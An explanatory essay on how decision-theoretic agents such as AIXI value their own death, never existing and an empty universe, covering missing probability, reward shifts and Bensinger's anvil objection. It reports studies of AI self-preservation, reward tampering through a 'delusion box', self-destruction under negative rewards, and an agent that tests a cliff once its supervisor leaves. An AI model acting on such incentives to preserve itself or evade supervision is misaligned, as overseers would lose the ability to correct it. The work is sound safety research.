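# What loss should an agent assign to its own death, to never existing, and to an empty universe?

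## Why does an agent need a number for outcomes in which it is absent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. The standard theory gives each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and recommends the option with the best weighted average. In most textbook cases the agent still exists when the outcome occurs, but in others it has died, its program never ran, or the universe contains nothing of the kind it cares about. The agent can't compute the average without numbers for these outcomes too, and a small change in one of them can lead it to end its existence when it would otherwise have protected it.

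### Loss and expected loss

Philosophers and economists usually call the number a utility, and more of it is better. A loss (L) is the same thing with its sign reversed, so that lower is better and a loss of −3 is preferable to a loss of 0. The expected loss of an option *a* is

E[L | *a*] = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · L(*o*),

where the sum runs over every outcome *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option. The rule of choice is to take the option with the least expected loss.

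The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an umbrella as its standard example. A walker must decide whether to take one when the probability of rain is 0.6. Restated as losses, getting wet has a loss of 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a loss of 5, and staying dry with free hands has a loss of 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the walker should take it. If the losses are instead 8, 6 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 6 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, so the walker should leave it. An agent therefore can't choose from a ranking of outcomes alone, because the choice also depends on how much worse one outcome is than another.

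Choices between lotteries reveal these distances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her preference scale. If Cardiff has loss 0 and Amsterdam loss 1, Bangkok has loss 1/4. If Cardiff has loss 1 and Amsterdam loss 5, Bangkok has loss 2, and these numbers describe the same traveller equally well. Each destination's loss is meaningful only relative to the losses of the other two. Likewise, a loss of 0 for death means nothing until we know the losses of the lives that the agent might lead instead.

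### Shifting every outcome, and shifting all but one

Adding a constant *c* to the loss of every outcome never changes an agent's choice. The probabilities of the outcomes sum to 1 under each option, so each option's expected loss rises by *c* and the order of the options doesn't change. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number also preserves the order.

The guarantee fails if even one outcome is left out of the shift. Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, posed a puzzle in which this happens. Stated as losses, vanilla ice cream has −3 and chocolate −8. A half chance of chocolate comes to −4, which is better than the −3 of certain vanilla. Subtract 4 from both flavours, and vanilla has −7 and chocolate −12. The half chance of chocolate now seems to come to −6, which is worse than certain vanilla. Readers who replied pointed out that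 the puzzle never mentions a third outcome, getting no ice cream, whose loss had stayed at 0. Once 4 is subtracted from that loss too, the gamble comes to −8 and is again better than certain vanilla.

Death can take the place of the missing ice cream. Suppose death has loss 0, a good life 0.2 and a bad life 0.8. The agent can choose certain death, a certain bad life, or an even chance of a good life or death. The table gives the expected loss of each option with these numbers and after each of two shifts.

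| Option | Original losses | 1 subtracted from the two lives only | 1 subtracted from all three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Certain bad life | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Even chance of good life or death | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| The agent's choice | certain death | the gamble | certain death |

The agent chooses death with the original numbers, and again when all of them are shifted, including the one for death. When the shift leaves out death, the agent takes the gamble. The good life is better than the bad one by 0.6 in all three columns, so the partial shift changed only the gap between being alive and being dead. This has the same effect as adding a fixed reward for being alive, whether the life is good or bad.

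The amount subtracted, *c*, also matters, even if the designer thinks of it as bookkeeping, because it determines which option the agent chooses. If *c* is subtracted only from the losses of the two lives, the agent chooses death when *c* is below 0.2 and the gamble when *c* is between 0.2 and 1.4. Above 1.4 it chooses the certain bad life, because it no longer accepts an even risk of death for a chance at a better one.

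Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that this happens in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent, as well as in toy examples. They define death as the agent receiving no more observations and performing no more actions. Death has value 0 whatever range the designer picks for the rewards, so it is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 (losses between −1 and 0) and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

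If an agent leaves death out of the sum, it has in effect given death a loss of 0, because a missing term contributes nothing. The agent could instead discard the cases in which it dies and scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. This also gives death a number, the average loss in the cases where the agent survives under the same option, which few people would choose deliberately. In the example above, the even gamble between a good life and death would then have an expected loss of 0.2, the same as a good life for certain. So would a gamble with one chance in a thousand of survival, so the agent would ignore the risk of death. The expected loss of certain death would be undefined, since no cases would remain to average over.

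### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An agent can be absent from an outcome in several ways, one of which is death. For example, a robot surveys a mine for two years, and then a flood destroys it and the only copy of its program. From then on, nothing in the world depends on what the robot would have done next, but it has already had two years of experience.

Suppose instead that the mining company cancels the project before anyone switches the robot on. The robot never exists, but the mine, the miners and everything else carry on. The empty universe is a more drastic case. It has no robot and no miners, only thin, cold gas in which nothing ever runs the robot's program or any other computation under consideration.

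The fourth outcome is a world that is bad by human standards. The robot may run without a fault for centuries while the people around it live in pain from birth to death. Although the robot is present, this outcome belongs with the other three because calling it worse than nothing means preferring the empty universe to it, and that comparison needs a number for each.

### Cartesian and physicalist agents

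How many of these outcomes an agent can describe depends on the model of agency behind it. A Cartesian agent, named after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, stands apart from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. AIXI is a Cartesian agent. Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that such an agent takes its own existence as an axiom, so the question of where it came from has no meaning for it. Its theories of the world are theories of its own input, which can make trivial events look momentous. In an interview with Filan (2022, AXRP episode 14), Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the agent's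 camera. The agent may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because "every pixel is black" is a very simple event when described in terms of its input. Such an agent can at best represent its death as something that happens to its stream of observations, and it cannot represent a world in which that stream never existed.

A physicalist agent is one of the computations that the universe may or may not run. Demski and Garrabrant's counterpart to Alexei is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's formal theory of such agents, starts from a bird's-eye description of the universe. The agent searches that description for places where its own source code is running, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. In this theory,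 a universe runs a computation if some physical facts depend on the computation's result. The essay *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the example of 7 × 9, which a universe runs if anyone ever works it out in their head or on a calculator, or lays out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. All four outcomes can be described in these terms. The robot is dead once nothing depends on its program's further outputs. If the robot never exists, nothing depends on any of its program's outputs, and in the empty universe nothing depends on the outputs of any program considered.

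Being able to describe an outcome does not always make its number matter. Kosoy tells Filan that an agent which finds no copy of itself in a possible world can, more or less, "safely ignore it". Under the rule of least expected loss, this is another case of the harmless shift. If the agent is nowhere in a world and its choice does not alter that world's probability, the world adds the same amount to the expected loss of every option, so the amount cancels whatever its size. The loss from death does not cancel, because the agent's earlier choices can make death more or less likely. The loss of never existing also matters in some decisions. The mining company has to weigh it when deciding whether to build the robot, and an agent that can start or prevent other computations must compare worlds that contain them with worlds that do not.

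### Selfish and non-selfish losses

An agent is selfish, in a technical sense unrelated to motives, if its loss depends only on the histories it experiences. A robot whose loss falls whenever its camera shows smiling people is selfish in this sense. It may work hard to make people happy, but a screen full of smiling faces in front of the lens would lower its loss just as well. A non-selfish robot's loss would depend on the people themselves, whether or not any camera was pointing at them.

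Kosoy and Appel distinguish selfish from unselfish goals with two examples, "my own happiness" and "Alice's happiness". The first goal refers to the agent that has it, so a formal statement of it must mention that agent's source code. The second is the same goal whoever has it. In their theory, the loss depends on computations in both cases. For a selfish agent, the relevant computation is the agent's own program. For an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible, it is a simulation of the physics that defines what a diamond is. The rule of least expected loss does not favour selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parent may prefer to sacrifice his own life rather than let his child die. Such a parent assigns a lower loss to dying while his child lives than to surviving while his child dies.

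A selfish agent cannot assign a different loss to each of the four outcomes. It has no experiences in a world where it never exists or in a universe where nothing runs, so it must assign both the same loss. Its death can have a different loss because it comes at the end of a history. Human misery matters to a selfish agent only as far as the agent's own experience reflects it. A non-selfish agent can assign a different loss to each outcome, and it may regard its own death as minor compared with the loss of everything else.

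The distinction is independent of the one between Cartesian and physicalist agents. A physicalist agent can be selfish if its loss depends only on the runs of its own program. A Cartesian agent can care about things it does not observe, although *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes it as more natural for the agent's observations to determine its rewards.

These distinctions make it possible to ask precisely what each kind of absence should cost:

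- What loss does an agent made of inputs and outputs give its own death when nobody has chosen one, and what does it mean when its probabilities sum to less than 1?
- How large must the loss for death be before the agent avoids death, and when is it so large that the agent accepts anything else instead?
- Why would a theory of physicalist agents rank the empty universe below every other, and does the empty universe have to share its loss with death?
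- Can a world be worse than nothing, and can a physicalist agent consistently prefer nothing to such a world?

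## How does an agent made of inputs and outputs represent its own death?

AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, assigns death a loss of 0, although its definition doesn't mention death. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its definition draws on every possible program, but its formulas show where the 0 comes from.

### A mixture over programs

In each cycle, AIXI sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every history.

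AIXI doesn't know what produces its percepts, so it considers every program that could. Each program reads the actions and prints percepts one after another. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight. When a percept arrives, the programs that printed something else drop out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ after the actions a₁…aₜ, up to a constant factor, as

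ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print these percepts when they read these actions. Dividing this number for a longer history by the number for the history one percept shorter gives ξ(e | h, a), the probability of the next percept e after history h and action a.

The value of taking action a after history h, and following a given policy from then on, is

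V(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r(e) + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hae)].

Here r(e) is the reward in percept e, and V(hae) is the policy's value after a and e are added to the history. The agent gives cycle t the weight γₜ, and Γₜ is the total weight of cycle t and all later cycles. Dividing by Γₜ makes the value a weighted average of reward per cycle. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. Since expected loss is −V, this policy minimizes expected loss.

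### Programs that stop printing

Suppose three programs fit the history so far, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first prints "light" as the next percept and the second prints "dark". The third enters an endless loop and never prints anything again. AIXI then gives "light" a probability of 1/2 and "dark" a probability of 1/4. These sum to only 3/4 because the third program's weight isn't assigned to any percept.

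No general method can identify programs like the third one in advance and exclude them. Someone who runs it sees only that it has printed nothing yet, and it might print in the next second or never. One can only run every program and, when it prints a percept, add its weight to that percept's probability. These estimates approach the true probabilities from below. Martin and colleagues trace the shortfall to this halting problem, since no mixture that one can approximate in this way both covers all computable environments and sums to 1.

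The AIXI literature calls the shortfall semimeasure loss. Missing probability is a safer name, because the shortfall is not a loss in the sense of a number for a bad outcome. After history h and action a it is

m(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ξ(e | h, a).

### Death as missing probability and death as a state

Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall m(h, a) as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as one interpretation of the shortfall. Under Martin and colleagues' definition, an agent dies in cycle t if it acts and the environment returns no percept. The exchange then stops for good, because a policy can pick an action only after a history that ends in a percept. This definition can represent any schedule of risks, such as 1 per cent in the first cycle and 3 per cent in the second, because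 some environment has exactly those missing probabilities.

In a more familiar model, death is a state that the agent enters and never leaves. It receives the same percept in every later cycle, whatever it does. The agent can no longer affect anything, so the observation in that percept makes no difference. The reward still matters because the agent took it into account while alive, when deciding what to risk.

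Theorem 5 of the 2016 paper connects the two models by adding a death percept with a reward of 0 to an environment with missing probability. This percept has exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. The probabilities in the new environment sum to 1, and according to the theorem every policy has the same value in both environments.

To prove this, Martin and colleagues split the sum in the value formula into two parts. The first covers histories without the death percept, which have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. The second covers histories with the death percept, which occur only in the new environment. Each of these contributes its probability multiplied by a reward of 0, so the second part equals 0. An agent whose probabilities sum to less than 1 therefore behaves exactly as if it assigned death a reward of 0 in every cycle, although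 its program never specifies that reward.

The equivalence holds only if the death percept has reward 0. Let V be a policy's value in that case, and let S be the share of its weighted future in which the agent expects to be alive under that policy. If the death percept had reward d, the policy's value would be V + d · (1 − S). If a designer instead leaves death as missing probability and adds c to the reward of every ordinary percept, the value becomes V + c · S. Risky policies have a smaller S than cautious ones, so adding c can reverse their ranking, as the partial shift did in the ice cream puzzle.

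### Rewards above and below zero

Martin and colleagues first study this effect in AIμ, an agent that doesn't need to learn because it knows the true environment, μ, from the start. AIμ uses the same value formula as AIXI. The paper assumes that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death (Theorem 7). Such an action has value 0, and any action with a nonzero value must have a positive one. If rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes an action that brings certain and immediate death whenever one is available (Theorem 8), because death still has value 0 while every action that might let the agent live has a negative value. The paper describes this second case as rewards between −1 and 0, but Theorem 8 does not cover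 a life with a reward of exactly 0 in every cycle, which has the same value as death.

Both theorems concern certain death, but most real choices involve only a risk of it. Suppose a robot in a mine has two cycles left, both with weight 1. In each cycle it can stay in a dry gallery, for a certain reward of 0.5, or go down a shaft. In the shaft, it is equally likely to receive a reward of 0.8 or to be destroyed by a flood, after which no percept comes. The robot works backwards from the last cycle, where going down has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 from staying. In the first cycle, going down has a value of 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.325, because the robot would stay in the gallery in the last cycle if it survived. This is less than the value of staying in both cycles, which is 0.5.

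Subtracting 1 from both rewards moves them from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, so the gallery now gives −0.5 and the shaft −0.2. The table shows the values if death remains missing probability, and if the designer adds a death percept and shifts its reward to −1 as well.

| Option | Rewards 0.5 and 0.8 | 1 subtracted, death still 0 | 1 subtracted, death also shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cycle: stay | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
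| Last cycle: go down | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| First cycle: stay | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| First cycle: go down | 0.325 | −0.075 | −0.675 |
| The robot's choice | stays twice | goes down at every chance | stays twice |

With the original rewards, the robot is certain to survive. With the shifted rewards and death left at 0, it goes down the shaft in the first cycle, goes down again if it survives, and dies with probability 3/4. It chooses the shaft mainly because the flood could kill it. If the robot could also cut its own power cable, that action would have value 0, making it the worst option under the original rewards and the best under the shifted ones.

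With non-negative rewards, the theorem guarantees that the robot won't cut the cable, but not that it will be cautious. If the gallery gave a reward of only 0.3, going down would still be the better choice in the last cycle, even with the original range, because it is worth 0.4.

### What the agent learns by surviving

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death. If the true environment is safe, meaning that it never has missing probability, the estimate goes to 0 as AIXI's history grows (Theorem 9). But the estimate also goes to 0 in an environment that is not safe.

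Martin and colleagues construct a safe counterpart to any risky environment μ by rescaling its percept probabilities to sum to 1 after every history. The percepts keep their relative odds, and death no longer occurs. They assume that this counterpart is among the environments the agent considers. By Theorem 10, the agent's belief in the risky environment relative to the safe counterpart never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a cycle in which the true environment could have killed it. This is because only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

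Suppose a robot thinks its mine is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10 per cent risk of a fatal flood in every cycle. It estimates the risk in the first cycle at 5 per cent. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds that the mine is risky by 0.9. After 10 cycles, it puts the probability that the mine is risky at 0.26 and estimates the flood risk at 2.6 per cent. After 50 cycles, its estimate is about 0.05 per cent, even if the mine is the risky one and the flood risk is still 10 per cent.

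The robot has used Bayes' rule correctly, although its conclusion looks like a mistake. If 1,000 such robots start in safe mines and 1,000 in risky ones, after 50 cycles about 1,000 remain in the safe mines and 5 in the risky ones. A surviving robot is therefore right to assign a probability of about 0.5% to being in a risky mine. The five in the risky mines are still badly misinformed, and no observation they survive to make will correct them.

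Theorem 11 extends the result from the two rival environments to AIXI's whole mixture. If the true environment is computable and risky, then with probability 1 AIXI's estimate of the risk of death goes to 0 along the actions it takes. The proof relies on AIXI's particular starting weights, so it does not apply to every agent that learns with a mixture. Under a constant risk of 10 per cent, an agent has no chance of surviving forever, so a claim that holds with probability 1 for endless histories is trivially true. The proof is more informative, because the same bound holds for endless histories drawn from the safe counterpart, which are the histories an agent would see if it kept surviving.

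The estimate concerns only the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent on a cliff, where staying put is safe and jumping is fatal. As long as the agent never jumps, it gets no evidence about whether jumping is harmless, so its belief that a jump might kill it does not fade. They write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The example shows how the agent can keep this belief, but not how it acquired it.

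### Bensinger's objection

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue between Bensinger and a fictional defender of AIXI named Xia, argues that AIXI could not form a sensible belief about its own death. In the main example, AIXI's robot body might drop an anvil on its own head. Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program that sends it percepts, so even with a detailed model of its own circuits, it has no hypothesis in which those circuits do its thinking. It can correctly predict that the anvil will flatten the metal case and still expect more percepts afterwards.

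Xia first proposes training the agent with a supervisor, who could lower its reward whenever it lifts something heavy above its head or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn which things the supervisor punishes, which would not include hazards the supervisor had not foreseen. The agent might also notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the reward button, and test the cliff once the supervisor has gone. Small punishments on the way to the edge would not rule out a large reward at the bottom.

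Xia then proposes adding programs that halt, so that the agent can consider the end of its percepts. Bensinger answers that such a program will always be longer than some program that prints the same history and then continues, because it needs an extra rule for stopping, which the agent has never seen in use. Xia points out that an agent that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then endless zeros. Bensinger accepts this but doubts that it helps, because the history of a robot heading for a cliff will not look like a countdown. Its rewards have gone up and down many times, and every earlier run of zeros has ended.

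Part of the objection fails on the 2016 reading. The mixture already includes programs that stop producing output, so nobody has to add them, and their weight is the missing probability. Wyeth makes this point in a comment on Bensinger's essay. He adds that the probability of the output stopping eventually approaches zero, but that this may still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

### Why a place for death is not evidence of it

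The rest of the objection concerns the programs' weights. Suppose one program reproduces everything the robot has seen and keeps printing after the anvil falls. A second program is identical except for a 20-bit rule that stops the output when an anvil hits the robot's head. The second program has 2^(−20), or about one millionth, of the first program's weight. Until an anvil falls, both programs print the same percepts, so no observation changes this ratio. As in the cliff example, the starting weights still determine the agent's belief about an untried action.

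Such a small probability of death would hardly deter the robot, even with non-negative rewards and a formula that handles death correctly. Suppose its present life has a value of 0.5 and it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that dropping the anvil will raise this value by 0.1. The expected gain is 0.0001 and the expected loss from death is about 0.0000005, so the robot would drop the anvil.

The calculation assumes that death needs an additional rule, and several readers of Bensinger's essay disputed this. The commenter Cyan argued that survival is the more complicated prediction. A program that models the physical world already includes the robot's hardware, and it would need a special exception to continue the robot's experiences after that hardware was destroyed. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must already treat the hardware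 as special, because it has to select one part of the world and output what happens there as percepts. Neither commenter calculated the lengths of the programs, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

What the robot expects after the anvil falls depends on how a program selects its percepts. If the program reads the signal from the camera and stops when there is no signal, the robot's death appears as missing probability, with value 0. If it prints a blank whenever the signal is absent, the robot expects an endless series of blank percepts. This is a death state, but its reward is the number that a blank signal encodes, which need not be 0. If the program prints whatever is found at the camera's old position, the robot expects to go on seeing the mine.

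In an example itaibn0 gives in the same discussion, AIXI runs on several machines that are in different cities and pool their data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent stops receiving data from that city and can no longer act there. From this experience, it could reasonably infer that losing all the machines would leave it unable to receive data or act anywhere. It would have learned that destruction brings blank input, but it would still never have observed its input end.

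AIXI learns less from watching others die than people do. Bensinger points out that humans who see other people die conclude that they will die too, because they regard themselves as the same kind of thing. The commenter matheist imagined several computable versions of AIXI in one room, each able to read the others' percepts. When an anvil falls on one of them, the others read a stream of garbage and conclude that anvils are to be avoided. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that for the survivors the destruction of a twin is only another percept, and their own input continues. Hutter, according to Wyeth, expects the anvil to cause no trouble in practice. An agent that watches its own hand write on paper will form a model of its body. Such a model would teach the agent what its body is for, but Bensinger doubts that this is enough, since some people accept that brain damage impairs the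 mind and still believe that the mind survives the complete destruction of the brain.

The 2016 reading therefore shows that AIXI can represent the end of its percepts and act on the probability it assigns to it, but not that this probability will be high in front of an anvil. The same weakness affects a safety proposal that Martin and colleagues tentatively make at the end of their paper. Designers could give an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, which would avoid having to specify a tripwire that a clever agent might circumvent. But Theorem 8 concerns an agent that knows which actions are fatal. A learning agent with negative rewards will seek death only through actions that it expects to end its percepts, and the more dangers it survives, the less it expects such dangers to end them.

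### Agents whose code lies in the environment

The doubts about evidence all arise from the separation between AIXI and its environment. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) removes part of that separation. Its agents resemble AIXI, but the environment can read and rewrite their code, which the paper calls mortality. The agents can also alter their own inputs at will, through what the paper calls a delusion box. Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and found that the reward-seeking agent, under reasonable circumstances, behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its code. An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum has nothing left to gain from the outside world, but a change to its code could end its access to that reward. Death in this model is a change to the agent's program, and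 the agent can take precautions against it as it would against any other event in the environment.

A more direct fix is to let AIXI predict its own actions with the same mixture that predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this variant, joint AIXI, in an environment that returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule. They show that joint AIXI's mixture never learns it on some sequences of actions, although the rule is obvious to a person. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 lets the predictor learn this environment and every other deterministic one that keeps producing percepts.

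Rescaling fixes the predictor without changing the relative odds of 0 and 1, so the original predictor must have eventually favoured the right percept over the wrong one while repeatedly leaving a substantial amount of probability missing. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI would keep assigning a substantial probability to its own death in a harmless environment, however long it survived. This is the opposite of Theorem 11's conclusion. The fix works by setting the missing probability to 0, which also removes the only way the 2016 reading can represent death.

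Other variants change which environments the agent can consider. AIXI is not computable, but every environment in its mixture can at least be approximated from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore outside that mixture. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, which uses a device called a reflective oracle to bring the agent and its environments to the same level of computability. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 survey of the path to machine superintelligence, credits a 2025 multi-agent extension of the theory with solving the problems of self-reference and of other AIXI agents. Agents of this kind could at least consider that a destroyed neighbour was the same sort of thing as themselves, which is the inference Bensinger finds missing, but they would still have to learn which machine was their own.

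### The end of the percepts and the end of the world

A program can stop printing percepts either by halting, which also ends the world it was computing, or while it continues to compute that world. Bensinger was referring to the first case when he said in the discussion that a halting program describes how everything could end, rather than a world without AIXI. Cyan replied that AIXI's hypotheses model whole universes and can easily include times when the agent is absent, which fits the second case.

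AIXI's choices do not depend on which of the two programs is right. Both add the same amount to the missing probability and give the rest of the future a value of 0. An action that kills only the robot therefore has the same expected loss as one that destroys the robot and everyone else, if the percepts before the end are the same. Changing the reward for death would not make the losses differ, because the new reward would apply in both cases.

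## Does missing probability mean death, ignorance or impossibility?

A program that stops printing percepts may describe a world in which the agent dies, or it may have nothing more to predict. Martin and colleagues take the first view and read missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops the second view, that missing probability is ignorance. Infra-Bayesianism, the decision theory underlying infra-Bayesian physicalism, also uses missing probability for cases that a hypothesis rules out as impossible. Missing probability gets a different loss under each reading, so agents with identical beliefs can make opposite choices.

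### Utilities for histories that break off

AIXI's standard formula adds up rewards and treats a history that breaks off like one that continues with rewards of 0, so it needs no separate value for the break. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for each whole history. For example, a rescue robot's utility might be 1 if it finds a trapped miner within a week and 0 if it doesn't. These two values don't determine the utility of a history that breaks off on the third day, while the robot is still searching.

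Under the death reading, the designer has to supply a utility for histories that end in death. Wyeth and Hutter treat the probability missing after a finite history as the probability that the history ends there. The probabilities of finite and endless histories then sum to 1, so the agent can take an ordinary expected utility over all of them.

The designer isn't entirely free to choose the utility of death. Wyeth and Hutter require that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility, because otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the cycle in which it first takes a certain action. It always gains by waiting one more cycle, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The requirement also applies to histories that break off, so the utility of dying in a very late cycle must be close to the utility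 of carrying on. A penalty for death that is as large in the ten-millionth cycle as in the tenth violates this requirement, so their proof that a best policy exists doesn't cover it. A penalty that shrinks along with the weights of later cycles is acceptable.

### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's mixture contains programs that stop because no general method can identify and remove them all. That is no reason to think that the world might stop. In a post about the paper *AIXI with General Utility Functions*, Wyeth writes that he doesn't consider the death reading sufficiently justified. The alternative is to treat the mixture as a practical way of pooling many forecasts, without assuming that any of the programs is true. On this reading, a program that stops gives no further forecast, rather than a forecast of death.

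In the earlier example, "light" had a probability of 1/2 and "dark" 1/4, and the third program's 1/4 was missing. If that program is a silent forecaster, its 1/4 could belong to either percept. The probability of "light" then lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and the agent has no grounds for picking any particular number. The most common remedy, due to Ray Solomonoff, ignores the silent program and rescales the rest, which gives "light" 2/3 and "dark" 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter instead keep every distribution in the range.

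A closed convex set of probability distributions like this one is called a credal set. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates such sets with two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the proportion in the second is unknown. By symmetry between the colours, a Bayesian gives red a probability of 50 per cent in both, but studies find that people systematically behave in ways that no single probability of red can explain. A credal set for the second urn could contain every probability of red from 30 to 70 per cent. An agent that judges bets by their worst case would pay up to 50 for a bet that pays 100 if a ball from the first urn is red, but only 30 for the same bet on the second.

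### The Choquet integral

Wyeth and Hutter calculate an agent's expected utility under ignorance with the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's beliefs guarantee to a utility of at least b.

Suppose the robot has one percept left, with a utility of 0.8 for "light" and 0.4 for "dark". Both percepts give at least 0.4, so for b up to 0.4 the guaranteed probability of getting at least b is 1. This includes the missing quarter, which must fall on one of the two percepts. For b between 0.4 and 0.8, only "light" gives at least b, and its guaranteed probability is 1/2. The integral is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6.

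The robot gets the same result if it assigns the missing quarter to "dark", since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. For the beliefs and bounded utilities considered here, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set. Rescaling would give 0.67, and treating the missing quarter as death with a utility of 0 would give 0.5.

The gap between 0.6 and 0.5 closes if the robot might also receive a third percept, such as a dead signal with a utility of 0, even if no program predicted it. The worst case then assigns the missing quarter of the probability to the dead signal, and the Choquet integral falls to 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard value function in the same way. If the rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals the standard value (Theorem 11). This is because the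 worst continuation of any history is a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the total, the same as if the history had ended.

### Where death and ignorance part

The two readings disagree when 0 isn't the lowest possible reward. In an environment that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls perilous, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the exchange before the reward arrives. The cycles have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the agent always takes action 2, its nth reward arrives with probability 2^(−n) and has weight 2^(−n), so the standard formula gives a value of 2/3. An agent that reads missing probability as death chooses action 1.

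The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that reads missing probability as ignorance assumes at worst that it will get 1 in every cycle after the gap. Under that assumption, always taking action 2 guarantees 1 per cycle, plus another 1 whenever the reward of 2 arrives. The guaranteed rewards are worth 1 in total and the extra ones are worth 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so the total is 4/3 and the agent chooses action 2. If the missing probability was really death, the agent has chosen badly because it could not represent an outcome worse than its worst percept.

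With negative rewards, the ignorance reading is safer. In the mine example, subtracting 1 from every reward sent the robot down the shaft because death stayed at 0. Suppose the original rewards include 0, even if no program predicts it. On the ignorance reading, the lowest possible reward moves with the others, from 0 to −1. In the last cycle, the shaft is worth 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6, less than the gallery's −0.5, so the robot stays in the gallery, as it did before the shift. The probabilities in every member of a credal set sum to 1, so shifting all the rewards shifts the value of every option equally.

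Any choice made by the Choquet integral can also be described as a choice under the death reading, with death assigned the lowest utility that any continuation of the history could have. If the rescue robot's percepts stop on the third day before it has found the miner, the worst continuation is one in which it never finds him, so death has utility 0. If it has already found him, every continuation has utility 1, so death has utility 1 too. The reverse isn't always possible, because a Choquet integral of the utilities of endless histories can't express a designer's view that death is worse than every continuation, or better than the worst one.

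Pessimism about the missing probability also has a technical advantage. For well-behaved, non-negative utilities, a computer can approximate the Choquet value from below. It starts by assuming the worst, and each percept it discovers by running the programs longer can only raise the estimate. Under the standard formula with negative rewards, a newly discovered percept can add a negative term and lower the estimate. Wyeth regards this as some evidence that pessimism is a natural response to ignorance, but calls for further study. The paper acknowledges that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism and that someone might find a principled way to rescale instead.

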